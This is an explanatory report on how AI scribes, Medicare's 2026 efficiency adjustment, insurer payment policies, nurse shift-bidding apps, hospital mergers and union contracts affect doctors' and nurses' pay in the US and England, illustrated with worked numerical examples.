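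More of the public evidence on higher billing concerns hospital stays. A review of private insurance claims from April 2022 to March 2025 found that, in one example, the share of maternity patients diagnosed with anaemia after giving birth rose from 4% to 12.3%, while transfusions barely changed (AJMC (2026)). This looks more like a change in record-keeping than in patients' health, but the review doesn't show that AI caused it. As with electronic records, extra diagnoses on a hospital bill also don't add to the doctor's wRVUs.

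Doctors may also see little of the money from extra diagnoses in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare. The government pays these plans more for sicker members, so recording diagnoses more completely raises a plan's income. Dai and colleagues note that doctors benefit only if their contract with the plan shares the increase. Riverside's 14% rise in one group of these diagnoses could therefore have earned insurers a lot of money without adding much to its doctors' income.

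Insurers have begun to cut payments. Since October 2025, Cigna has automatically paid for many visits billed at level 4 or 5 at one level lower unless the notes clearly support the higher level. Aetna Better Health applies similar reviews. Several other insurers have paused or withdrawn such policies after doctors and state regulators objected. Legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills to restrict AI-based payment reductions.

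Moving a visit from level 4 to level 3 lowers its value from 1.92 to 1.30 wRVUs, so insurers would have to downgrade about three visits a week to cancel the UCSF gain. If the employer credited only the code the insurer accepted, the doctor would lose the $4,700. If it credited the doctor's original code, the employer would bear the loss, at least until the next contract review.

Medicare's administrator, Mehmet Oz, also expects AI to "turbocharge" billing and raise costs before it produces savings (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*). Participants at the Peterson institute's meeting generally supported lowering prices in response. The April report suggests adjusting what insurers pay for level 4 and 5 visits at practices whose billing suddenly increases. It also suggests that payers consider, in the longer term, revaluing RVUs to reflect how AI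 changes the time and effort that services require. Unlike the first proposal, this would lower pay for every doctor who bills for level 4 and 5 visits on a wRVU contract, including those without a scribe.

Small practices are the most exposed to a general cut in fees. According to GAO, the US government's audit office, they may be unable to afford scribes or the technical support and training that scribes require. Dai and colleagues warn that late adopters could miss the temporary gain and then be paid lower rates. If scribes raise the average bill per visit by 3% and insurers respond by cutting all visit fees by 3%, a practice with a scribe would earn about the same per visit as before, minus the subscription. An independent practice that has no scribe and collects $400,000 a year from visits would lose $12,000, all of it from the owners' income.

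## Medicare's efficiency cut and the pay record to 2026

In January 2026 Medicare made a 2.5% cut, which it calls an efficiency adjustment, to the wRVUs of most services that aren't defined by time. Earlier cuts, such as those to cataract surgery, followed a review of the particular procedure. The 2026 cut applies to about 7,700 services at once, and Medicare didn't check whether each had become faster.

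### Where the 2.5% comes from

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, took the number from an index of doctors' practice costs. Each year the index includes a deduction for productivity, based on average growth over ten years across all private non-farm businesses. American College of Cardiology's *Efficiency Adjustment Explainer* lists the five deductions that CMS added together for 2022 to 2026:

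0.2% + 0.5% + 0.4% + 0.6% + 0.8% = 2.5%

The result reflects factories, shops and software companies as much as medicine. CMS argues that procedures, scans and tests should take less time as they become more common, doctors gain experience and technology improves, according to *Health Headlines* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm King & Spalding. Medicare doesn't revalue every service every year, so a fee can be based on an outdated time estimate for a long time.

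CMS plans to repeat the adjustment every three years, next in 2029. The next cut could be larger. *CMS Releases CY 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule* (Franco and Crossan, 2025) reports that more recent productivity data would have produced a 3.6% cut, but CMS chose to start with the lower figure.

AI could therefore lower a surgeon's fees even if it never made an operation faster. The effect would be gradual because the cut depends on a ten-year average of productivity growth. If AI raised productivity growth across the economy by one percentage point in each of three years, the average would be 0.1 points higher in the first year, 0.2 in the second and 0.3 in the third. Together, these increases would add 0.6 points to the next cut.

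### Who is exempt

Office visits, care management, behavioural health, maternity care, most therapy services and anything on Medicare's telehealth list are exempt from the cut. Services new in 2026 are also exempt, because doctors had no time to get faster at them. AMA's *2026 Medicare Physician Payment Schedule and Quality Payment Program Final Rule* (2025) counts only 656 exempt services and puts the share of services affected at 91%. The 91% figure overstates the effect on some doctors, such as family doctors, whose work is mostly office visits.

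The exemptions don't match where AI saves time. AI scribes mainly shorten the paperwork for office visits, which Medicare exempted from the cut. Radiologists get 2.5% fewer wRVUs for most scans, whether or not they use AI.

### A small cut to fees and a larger one beside it

The adjustment lowers a fee by less than 2.5%, because fees also cover overhead and malpractice insurance. The AMA estimates that it reduces total payment to most specialties by about 1%. Medicare puts such savings back into other fees, so the adjustment and other revaluations together raised the conversion factor by 0.49%. Services exempt from the adjustment therefore gained slightly.

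Congress's temporary 2.5% increase hid the cut in its first year. A service that counted for 10 wRVUs in 2025 shows how:

| | wRVUs | Conversion factor | Medicare's payment for the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10.00 | $32.3465 | $323.47 |
| 2026 | 9.75 | $33.4009 | $325.66 |
| 2027 | 9.75 | $32.63 | $318.14 |

Medicare pays 0.7% more for the surgeon's work in 2026 than in 2025, but will pay 1.6% less in 2027 than in 2025 unless Congress acts.

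Many specialists lost more from another change in the same rule. CMS reduced what it pays doctors for overhead when they work in a hospital or surgery centre, because fewer of them now also run their own office. Payments for services in those settings fell by 7% on average, and payments for services in offices rose by 4%. Goldberg (2025), in *Final CY 2026 Revisions to Payment Policies*, reproduces CMS's estimates by specialty, which leave out the general rise in the conversion factor:

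| Change in Medicare payments, 2026 | From work values | From overhead | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family practice | 0% | +3% | +3% |
| Radiology | −1% | −1% | −2% |
| Ophthalmology | 0% | −1% | −2% |
| Orthopaedic surgery | 0% | −3% | −3% |
| Neurosurgery | −1% | −5% | −5% |

The components don't always add up because of rounding and small changes in insurance costs. The work column also includes revaluations of individual services.

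Nicola and Nicola, writing for the American College of Radiology, give the same 2% loss for diagnostic radiology but attribute it to the efficiency adjustment. According to CMS's table, about half of the loss comes from cuts to overhead payments, which don't change the wRVUs in employed doctors' contracts.

### The objections and Medicare's replies

The AMA and the cardiologists object that a single economy-wide number can't describe thousands of different services. Some evidence from surgery supports them. A 2025 *Journal of the American College of Surgeons* study of about 1.7 million operations found that they took roughly 3% longer in 2023 than in 2019. Patients may have become sicker over those years, so technology could still have saved some time, but the study doesn't support cutting the time estimates for surgery across the board.

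CMS replies that the AMA surveys behind the existing estimates are unreliable too, according to Healthcare Dive. The agency also says it needs the adjustment to correct the long undervaluation of primary care. The surveys' weaknesses justify measuring how long services take, but not using economy-wide productivity as a substitute.

Medicare applies the 2.5% cut to a service even if doctors had been surveyed within the past year about the time and work it takes. If the survey had already found that a procedure was faster, Medicare may cut its value twice, once for the measured gain in speed and once for the assumed gain in efficiency.

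Cardiologists also object that hospitals get an annual increase for rising costs before the same productivity deduction is applied. Hospital rates were due to rise by 2.4%, which is 3.2% for costs minus 0.8% for productivity. Doctors get no such automatic increase, and only Congress can grant one. This is a fair complaint about how slowly doctors' fees grow, but it doesn't show that the work values of procedures are correct relative to those of office visits.

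The American College of Cardiology warns that endless cuts would eventually bring the values of affected services close to zero. At 2.5% every three years, the cuts would take about 80 years to halve those values. A more realistic concern for a mid-career surgeon is that four rounds, the last in 2035, would lower them by just under 10%.

Others questioned whether CMS had the legal power to make the cut. The agency pointed to a law that lets it adjust relative values for "changes in medical practice", and argued that such changes had caused the gains in efficiency. The AMA had trouble reproducing the 2.5% figure, because the government keeps revising the productivity data and the version CMS used is no longer public.

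### What changed for 2027

The final rule for 2027, released in November 2026, cuts most doctors' rates by 2.3%, a larger cut than CMS first proposed (Halleman, 2026, *Medicare finalizes physician pay cut for 2027*). Congress hadn't extended the temporary increase by mid-November, though KFF expected lawmakers to discuss it before the session ended.

When a visit and a minor procedure take place on the same day, the rule will also cut Medicare's payment for the cheaper of the two by 20%, because CMS believes the fees partly cover the same work. If the visit pays $132 and the procedure $90, the practice receives $18 less. Office visits were exempt from the efficiency adjustment, but this cut can apply to them when the visit is the cheaper service.

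CMS's announcement doesn't mention AI in any of the measures it lists under payment integrity and waste, but the agency says that a simpler rate-setting formula will let payment adapt to changes in how doctors deliver care. CMS may also rely less on the AMA in future. The Endocrine Society's *CY 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule Summary* describes the proposed rule as a possible move in that direction, because CMS offered several billing codes of its own to replace the AMA's. If CMS also began to time services itself, for example from electronic records, it could lower fees for the services AI makes faster, and do so sooner than it would using the surveys.

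### How the cut reaches an employed surgeon

Suppose a surgeon produced 8,000 wRVUs in 2025, all from services that Medicare cut, and earned $60 for each, or $480,000. In 2026 the surgeon does exactly the same operations. Under Medicare's new values they count for 7,800 wRVUs. The effect on pay depends on what the employer does:

| Employer's choice | wRVUs credited | Pay rate per wRVU | Pay | Change |
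|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the 2025 values | 8,000 | $60.00 | $480,000 | 0 |
| Use the 2026 values at the old rate | 7,800 | $60.00 | $468,000 | −$12,000 |
| Use the 2026 values and raise the rate | 7,800 | $61.54 | $480,000 | 0 |

Only the second choice lowers pay. If the contract credits whatever values Medicare currently uses, this happens automatically, without a manager deciding on a cut. A surgeon with a salary and a bonus can lose a large part of the bonus. For example, if the bonus is $60 for each wRVU above 7,000, a surgeon whose credited wRVUs fall from 8,000 to 7,800 gets a bonus of $48,000 instead of $60,000.

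An employer that made this choice in 2026 couldn't fully justify it by citing Medicare's payment for the work. If all the surgeon's patients were on Medicare, that payment would have risen from $258,772 to $260,527, while the surgeon's pay fell by $12,000. The employer could more reasonably cite lower overhead payments for operations in hospitals, or the 2027 rates, which lower the payment for the work to $254,514.

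The consulting firm VMG Health expects measured productivity to fall for specialists who mainly do procedures, even if they treat as many patients as before. Its *How the 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Could Affect Physician Compensation Models* suggests that employers may need to reassess their pay plans, and notes that some contracts tie both a minimum salary and a bonus to productivity.

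There seems to be no public count of employers that have adopted the new values. Keeping the old ones is practical, since medical groups reported their output to AMGA under both the earlier and revised values after the 2021 revaluation. But many groups go years without updating their pay method, and if a surgeon's contract with one of them follows Medicare's current values, the surgeon loses the $12,000 unless someone intervenes.

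The average loss is probably much smaller. Gottlieb and colleagues estimate from tax records that a 1% cut in Medicare's rates lowers a doctor's earnings by about 0.24%, or $1,150 for this surgeon. That estimate averages over salaried doctors, owners and doctors on productivity pay, so it can't predict the effect under a particular contract.

### Doctors' pay and output

The cut came after several years in which doctors' pay had risen slowly. Kaufman Hall, a consulting firm that tracks employed doctors, finds that output per doctor has risen by 7% since 2023, pay by 6% and revenue per wRVU has fallen by 1%. The other surveys cover 2025 alone:

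| Source | Period | Pay | Output | Pay per wRVU, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman Hall | Since 2023 | +6% | +7% | −1% |
| AMGA | 2025 | +4.3% | +2.4% | +1.9% |
| MGMA | 2025 | +2.2% (primary care) | Down | Up, if primary care output also fell |
| Doximity | 2025 | +2% | Not measured | – |

Employers don't seem to be keeping a larger share of what doctors bring in, even though Kaufman Hall's figures show them paying less per wRVU. If each doctor produces 7% more and each unit brings in 1% less, revenue per doctor has risen by about 6%, the same as pay. The drop in pay per wRVU therefore fits lower payments from insurers at least as well as it fits tougher contracts.

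Pay grew faster than output in AMGA's data, which suggests there was no general reset of contracts. After inflation, total pay rose by about 1.6% in AMGA's data and fell by 0.7% in Doximity's.

The surveys' results differ partly because they cover different doctors. AMGA's data come from large medical groups, many of them part of a health system. MGMA also covers smaller and independent practices, and its 2.2% figure is for primary care only. Doximity asks individual doctors what they earned, including owners, who may count profit differently from the way an employer counts salary. Doximity also reports averages, which very high earners can raise much more than the medians AMGA and MGMA use.

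The doctors surveyed also change from year to year. If a surgeon earning $600,000 retires and a new one starts on $400,000, the average falls without anyone taking a pay cut. Doximity's 2% average also combines different specialties, including radiology, where pay rose much faster.

Doximity reports that doctors' average pay was about 3% lower in 2025 than in 2017 after inflation. Consumer prices rose by about 31% over that period, so pay must have risen by roughly 27% before adjusting for inflation. Inflation was fastest in 2021 and 2022, before AI scribes were common, so AI probably doesn't explain most of the loss.

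### Nurses' wages

Nurses have done better than doctors on this measure, according to the wage surveys of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics:

| Median annual wage | May 2019 | May 2024 | Change after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered nurses | $73,300 | $93,600 | +4% |
| Licensed practical and vocational nurses | $47,480 | $62,340 | +7% |
| Nurse practitioners | $109,820 | $129,210 | −4% |
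| All US workers | $39,810 | $49,500 | +1% |

The number of registered nurse jobs also grew by about a tenth. Wages and employment rose together, which suggests that demand for nurses grew faster than supply. The pandemic is the obvious cause, because hospitals needed more nurses just as many were leaving. Registered nurses' median wage after inflation had fallen by about 3% between 2010 and 2019, so even after the later gain it was only slightly higher in 2024 than in 2010.

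Nurse practitioners are an exception. Employers have been adding them, partly as a cheaper alternative to doctors, yet their median wage did not keep up with prices. A rapid increase in graduates could explain this, because it puts more people on starting pay and gives employers more candidates to choose from. Workers who take over doctors' tasks may therefore not share in the saving.

These surveys would miss some of AI's effects even if the data ran to 2026. They exclude overtime and extra pay for night shifts. If software reduced nurses' paperwork and they stopped staying late to finish it, their earnings could fall while the median wage in the table stayed the same. Each year's estimate also draws on about three years of survey responses, which smooths out sudden changes.

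### Why the trends can't isolate AI

Even a large effect of AI would be hard to find in these numbers. If no doctors used an AI scribe in 2024, a third used one in 2025, and those who did produced 5.8% more, the gain in the UCSF study, average output would rise by 1.9%. That would account for most of the growth AMGA found, but MGMA found that output fell in the same year. The gap between the two surveys is at least as large as the effect, so neither can confirm it.

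At the same time, patients were getting older, employers in many specialties were short of doctors, and insurers were paying less per wRVU. Any of these changes can affect pay without AI. A shortage raises pay and encourages employers to buy AI, so pay and AI purchases can rise together even if AI does not raise pay. As with electronic records, hospitals may also buy AI as part of a cost-cutting plan that already includes smaller raises.

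The lack of a visible fall in pay is also only weak evidence that AI hasn't held pay down, because a national trend can't show what would have happened without AI. Doctors' pay might have grown by 6% instead of 4.3% if employers hadn't kept some of the savings. Difference-in-differences studies like those of AI scribes would help if they also recorded pay.

The efficiency adjustment will make the 2026 surveys harder to interpret. If the surgeon does the same work for the same $480,000 and the employer reports output under Medicare's new values, pay per wRVU will rise by 2.6%. An analyst could easily mistake that for a raise, or miss a real cut of the same size, unless the survey converts both years to the same values.

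## Employers, unions and bargaining over AI

Nurses' and doctors' share of the gain from AI depends partly on how easily they can change employers. Unions and national pay systems can also limit the share employers keep.

### Hospital mergers and wages

Mergers are a useful test of employers' power because they leave staff with fewer places to work but don't make the work less valuable. In *Employer Consolidation and Wages*, Prager and Schmitt (2021) used difference-in-differences to compare wages in US areas where local hospitals merged between 2000 and 2010 with wages in areas without mergers. They included every hospital in an area because even hospitals that didn't merge can offer smaller raises once their staff have fewer alternatives.

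The two economists divided 84 mergers into four groups by how much each one concentrated local employment. They measured concentration with an index that adds the squares of employers' percentage shares. If two hospitals that each employ 37% of an area's hospital staff merge, their contribution to the index rises from 2,738 (37² + 37²) to 5,476 (74²), an increase of 2,738. The average increase in the group with the largest increases was 2,764, according to *Competitive labor markets boost wage growth*, their summary in Microeconomic Insights.

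Wages grew more slowly only after the mergers in that top group, and only for some staff:

| Staff | Wages over the next four years, compared with no merger | Annual wage growth |
|---|---|---|
| Unskilled, such as cafeteria workers | No measurable effect | No measurable effect |
| Skilled but non-medical, such as benefits administrators | −4.0% | About 1 point slower |
| Nursing and pharmacy | −6.8% | About 1.7 points slower |

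Wages normally grew by 3% to 4% a year, according to NIHCM's *Labor Market Power*, so few people would have noticed a cut. Suppose a nurse manager earns $80,000 and would normally get raises of 3.5% a year. After four years the salary would be about $91,800, or about $85,600 with the 6.8% loss. The lower salary is still a raise, but if prices rose by 2.5% a year, the manager would need about $88,300 to keep up with them.

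The differences between groups make sense because a cafeteria worker can move to a school or a hotel, while a hospital pharmacist has fewer options. Mergers between hospitals in different areas had no effect on wages, so cost-cutting by new managers probably wasn't the cause. The 6.8% loss is slightly more than the monopsony formula gives when e falls from 4 to 3. But Prager and Schmitt found no sign that the merged hospitals employed fewer people, which suggests that staff had simply lost bargaining power.

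The evidence on ordinary nurses is less direct than it looks, because the "nursing and pharmacy" group consists of nursing administration and pharmacy employees, according to an earlier version of the paper (Prager and Schmitt, 2019). The data also leave out fringe benefits and many doctors. Two older studies cited in that version found no effect of mergers on hospital pay, though neither looked separately at the largest mergers. One of them, Currie and colleagues (2005), found that nurses worked harder after mergers for the same wages, which is a cut in pay per unit of work.

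None of these mergers involved AI, but a hospital in the same position could also keep more of what an AI tool saves.

### Fewer doctors work in private practice

Doctors' bargaining position has changed too. The share of American doctors working in practices wholly owned by doctors fell from 60.1% in 2012 to 42.2% in 2024, according to *Smaller share of doctors in private practice than ever before* (Garvey, 2025), an article on the AMA's survey. The share working for a hospital or a hospital-owned practice rose from 29.0% to 46.7%. Private equity firms owned the practices of 6.5% of doctors in 2024, up from 4.5% in 2022.

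The most common reason for selling a practice was to negotiate better payment rates with insurers, which 70.8% called important or very important. Nearly 65% cited access to costly resources. A sale can therefore increase a practice's revenue while weakening the doctor's claim to it, including any gain from AI.

The shift away from private practice has gone much further in some specialties than in others. About 70% of ophthalmologists still work in private practice, compared with 47% of radiologists. Some of these doctors are employees rather than owners of their practices. National figures from Kaufman Hall also don't show employers keeping a larger share of what doctors bring in.

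### Apps on which nurses bid for shifts

Some software affects pay more directly than an AI scribe does, because it helps set wages. Companies such as ShiftKey, Clipboard Health, CareRev and ShiftMed run apps that match nurses and nursing assistants with individual shifts at hospitals and nursing homes. On ShiftKey and Clipboard Health, workers can compete for a shift by offering to work it for less.

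Wells and Spilda (2024), in *Uber for Nursing*, interviewed 15 registered nurses and 14 nursing assistants who had used the apps. The nurses reported earning an average of $59 an hour, compared with $45.42 for employed nurses nationally. The assistants reported $22, compared with $18.33. So the apps can pay 20% to 30% more per hour than an ordinary job, even with bidding.

But an app's hourly rate doesn't reflect that many of the workers are contractors without benefits who aren't paid for time spent searching and bidding. CareRev pays nothing if a hospital cancels a shift more than two hours before it starts. If a nurse on $59 an hour lost one shift in five this way and couldn't replace those shifts, she would average $47.20 for each hour she had set aside for work, close to an employed nurse's wage.

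One nursing assistant, Ashley, earned about $23 an hour on ShiftKey but took home roughly $13 after costs. ShiftKey charged $6 a shift, plus $2 for immediate payment. Those fees come to $1 an hour on an eight-hour shift, so most of the difference must come from unpaid time and other costs. AI Now Institute's *Primer on Gig Nursing* (2026) gives a 2026 example with fees of $7.97 a shift.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, makes a stronger accusation in *Uber for Nursing* (2026). It warns of "surveillance wages", where a company uses personal data, possibly including signs of debt, to work out how little someone will accept. Workers report seeing different rates for the same shift, which is compatible with personalised pay but doesn't show that any nursing app uses debt data. Wells, who worked on both reports, told Proof News (*Nurses Bid for Shifts on AI-Powered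 Gig Apps*) that many apps block very low bids and that she doesn't know who sets the minimum. Clipboard Health and ShiftKey didn't immediately reply when Fortune (2026) asked them about the report.

### The employers' case for flexible pricing

The AI Now Institute acknowledges that many nurses want more control over their hours. A nurse who can only work while their children are at school may prefer choosing shifts on an app to a fixed rota. Hospitals also want to fill gaps quickly. SSM Health, which has more than two dozen hospitals, used ShiftMed to fill 21,000 shifts in one quarter.

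The apps compete with staffing agencies, and replacing an agency needn't lower the nurse's pay. Suppose an agency charges a hospital $90 an hour and pays the nurse $60. If the hospital finds the same nurse through an app that charges $75 in total, it saves $15 an hour and the nurse can still earn $60.

Pricing software can also reduce what nurses earn as a group, without cutting anyone's wage, by limiting bonuses to shifts that are hard to fill. A manager at Mercy, a large Midwestern health system, told an industry magazine that it uses AI to offer the most money where the need is greatest. An administrator using another company's tool said that without it, "we would probably blanket a pay increase" for anyone who picked up a shift. That is one of the clearest statements from an employer that software holds down what it pays staff. Suppose a hospital has 100 open shifts of 12 hours, and only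 20 are hard to fill. A bonus of $10 an hour costs $12,000 if it applies to every shift and $2,400 if it applies only to the hard ones, so nurses as a group earn $9,600 less. But without the software, a hospital short of money might have offered no bonus and left the 20 shifts empty.

The effect on permanent staff is less certain. Wells and Spilda cite research by Lien (2023), who found that some nursing homes took in more residents to cover the high price of nurses hired through apps. Their permanent staff then had heavier caseloads and lower salaries. However, homes that rely on apps may already have had money and staffing problems.

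Lawmakers in at least 17 states have considered bills to regulate the apps differently from staffing agencies, and eight more states have exempted platform work from certain laws. The AI Now Institute fears that nurses will lose protections as Uber drivers did. If the bills determine whether a worker is entitled to a minimum wage or overtime, they could affect pay more than the bidding software does.

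### Monitoring and the pace of work

An employer can also use software to get more work for the same wage. In The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026), seven current and former call-centre nurses at Kaiser Permanente said that managers routinely criticised them for calls longer than 15 minutes and that call time counted towards a monthly score. They said Kaiser has also used AI to rate their empathy and tone of voice.

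Kaiser denies using average call time to assess performance and says people oversee its tools. This conflicts with the nurses' account, and only the scoring records could show which is right. The nurses didn't describe a pay cut, and one of them, a union steward, had never seen anyone fired over long calls. Still, if monitoring led a nurse on an hourly wage to take five calls an hour instead of four, pay per call would fall by 20%. Some doctors report similar pressure to do more because of AI.

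### What unions have won on AI

About 20% of American nurses belong to a union, compared with 12% of all workers, according to Wells and Spilda. Unions appear to protect pay when employers gain power. Prager and Schmitt found that mergers slowed nurses' wage growth less where more nurses were union members.

Kaiser and the Alliance of Health Care Unions agreed in August 2025 on the most detailed public contract text on AI. The text, which appears in *AI and Technology* (2026) by UNAC/UHCP, one of the Alliance's unions, creates a task force with five members from each side. It can discuss AI projects and make recommendations, but it has no veto. Kaiser must tell the union about any new AI that monitors productivity or performance, "per local practice". The contract's AI article doesn't mention wages or a share of savings.

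The union, UNAC/UHCP, describes its achievement more ambitiously, telling members in *Contracts & Bargaining* that it secured language to ensure AI "does not come at the expense of" skilled professionals. Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026), who observed the talks, concluded in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* that the agreement's statement of values sets no clear, enforceable guardrails. Their criticism deserves weight because they generally praise the agreement.

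The unions had asked for more, including a say from the moment managers identify a problem AI might solve and a full list of the AI tools already in use. Managers replied that such a list might not be feasible. One manager also worried that a promise to involve workers "at inception" would lead to many grievances, because nobody could define when a project began.

An older agreement, which the AI article refers to, protects Kaiser's staff better. It shields them from layoffs caused by restructuring or new technology, and it helped when Kaiser introduced electronic records. But protection from layoffs doesn't normally stop an employer from leaving a post empty when someone retires.

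Kaiser can also share savings with workers, though not through the AI article. A separate joint task force looks for ways to cut costs, which helps to meet targets that trigger bonuses across the workforce. An AI tool that helped Kaiser reach a target could therefore raise pay. The contracts raise wages by 21.5% over their life for more than 61,000 employees, according to Kaiser Permanente's *Alliance unions ratify new contracts* (2026), but these raises had little to do with AI. Union leaders argued that wages had fallen behind inflation, and Kaiser pointed to difficult economic conditions.

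About 15,000 nurses in New York went on strike in January 2026, and the last of them voted to return after 41 days. The New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA) says that its new contracts, which cover over 20,000 nurses at 12 hospitals, include safeguards against AI for the first time. NYSNA's *After 41 Days, Historic Nurse Strike Ends* (2026) doesn't give the wording of these safeguards. NYSNA says that a separate contract at a Brooklyn hospital includes provisions to protect nurses' clinical judgement. Such provisions can help a nurse who disagrees with an algorithm, but they don't affect the nurse's pay.

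| Contract | On AI | On jobs or staffing | On pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser and the Alliance | Consultation, and notice of monitoring tools | Older agreement against layoffs | +21.5% over the contracts |
| NYSNA, 12 hospitals | "Safeguards", wording not given | Enforceable staffing standards | More than 12% over three years |
| NYSNA, Brooklyn Methodist | Protection of clinical judgement | Enforceable staffing standards | +4% a year |

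The staffing standards may do more than the AI clauses to protect nurses' jobs. Suppose a hospital has 60 patients and 12 nurses on 12-hour shifts, and software saves each nurse 1.2 hours of paperwork per shift. The total saving is 14.4 hours, more than one full shift, so the hospital could manage with 11 nurses. If the contract requires one nurse for every five patients, the hospital has to keep all 12. The nurses get an easier shift instead of more money, and the hospital saves much less. The example also shows that small time savings across many nurses can add up to a job, which weakens Kaiser's reply to workers who rallied for job protections, that AI "automates tasks, not jobs" (Becker's Hospital Review's *Kaiser Permanente workers rally for AI job protections*).

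More contracts are likely to cover AI. NYSNA belongs to National Nurses United, the largest American union for registered nurses, which published principles on AI in 2024. The national union's Californian affiliate began negotiating for 25,000 Kaiser nurses in July 2026, after a one-day strike over AI in March. Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital won AI protections in a new contract that autumn, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026).

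### Pay awards in the English NHS

England's National Health Service (NHS) pays nurses, therapists and most other staff on a national scale called Agenda for Change. Doctors have separate national contracts. Each year the government, employers and unions give evidence to two independent pay review bodies, which recommend raises that ministers can accept or reject. For 2025–26 the government proposed 2.8%, but ministers accepted the review bodies' recommendations of 3.6% for Agenda for Change staff and 4% for doctors, plus £750 for doctors in training.

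The government links pay to productivity across public services as a whole. In the Autumn 2024 Budget, the Treasury stated that above-inflation raises would be affordable in the medium term only if funded by higher productivity. The June 2025 Spending Review set the NHS an annual productivity growth target of 2%. Neither policy gives staff a fixed share of their own hospital's savings.

An AI project that fails to save money could affect jobs at a hospital trust before it affects salaries. Suppose a trust with a pay bill of £300 million has budgeted for a 2.8% raise, but the award is 3.6% and it gets no extra funding. It has to find another £2.4 million. If AI scribes reduce spending on agency staff and overtime by that amount, the saving covers the gap. If the scribes save nothing, the nurses still get 3.6%, but the trust may have to leave 50 posts unfilled at £48,000 each.

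Savings across the whole NHS could make larger pay awards affordable. But the review bodies also consider recruitment and retention, so if AI eased staff shortages, it would weaken one of the unions' best arguments for a higher award. If staff met the 2% target while their pay only kept up with inflation, pay per unit of care would fall by about 9% in real terms over five years.

The British Medical Association, the main doctors' union, has so far fought over issues other than AI. Its resident doctors, who are still in training, began striking in 2023 over the value their pay had lost since 2008. The later dispute was also about a lack of training posts.

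### Shortages, licences and nursing assistants

A shortage of clinicians often protects their pay better than a contract clause does. Radiologists received large raises while AI spread through their specialty, and hospitals pay nurses booked through apps more than nurses they employ because they need someone at short notice.

Wells and Spilda dispute that the United States has a nursing shortage. About 5 million people hold a registered nurse's licence and 3.3 million work as nurses, while there are 187,000 openings. They argue that many nurses refuse to work under bad conditions. That may be true, but some licence holders have retired or changed careers. Wages depend on how many nurses will take a job on the terms offered. If many refuse, hospitals have to improve pay or conditions, however many people hold licences.

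A licence protects clinicians from untrained competitors but doesn't guarantee them a job. In 2025, about 30,000 doctors applied for roughly 10,000 British specialty training posts. Specialised training can also limit people to a few employers, as it probably did for the pharmacy staff in the merger study.

Nursing assistants' qualifications protect them much less. In the United States they need a high school education and one or two months of training, so an employer can replace them fairly quickly. Four of the 29 workers Wells and Spilda interviewed earned so little that they qualified for public health insurance, and two had no insurance.

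On the other hand, many assistants could find similarly paid work outside healthcare, which limits how far a nursing home can cut their wages. If bed sensors saved a home $2 for every hour an assistant worked, it would have little reason to raise wages by $2 while it could still hire assistants at $18.33 an hour. But it couldn't easily cut wages to $16.33 if a nearby warehouse offered $18, so it would be more likely to schedule fewer hours.
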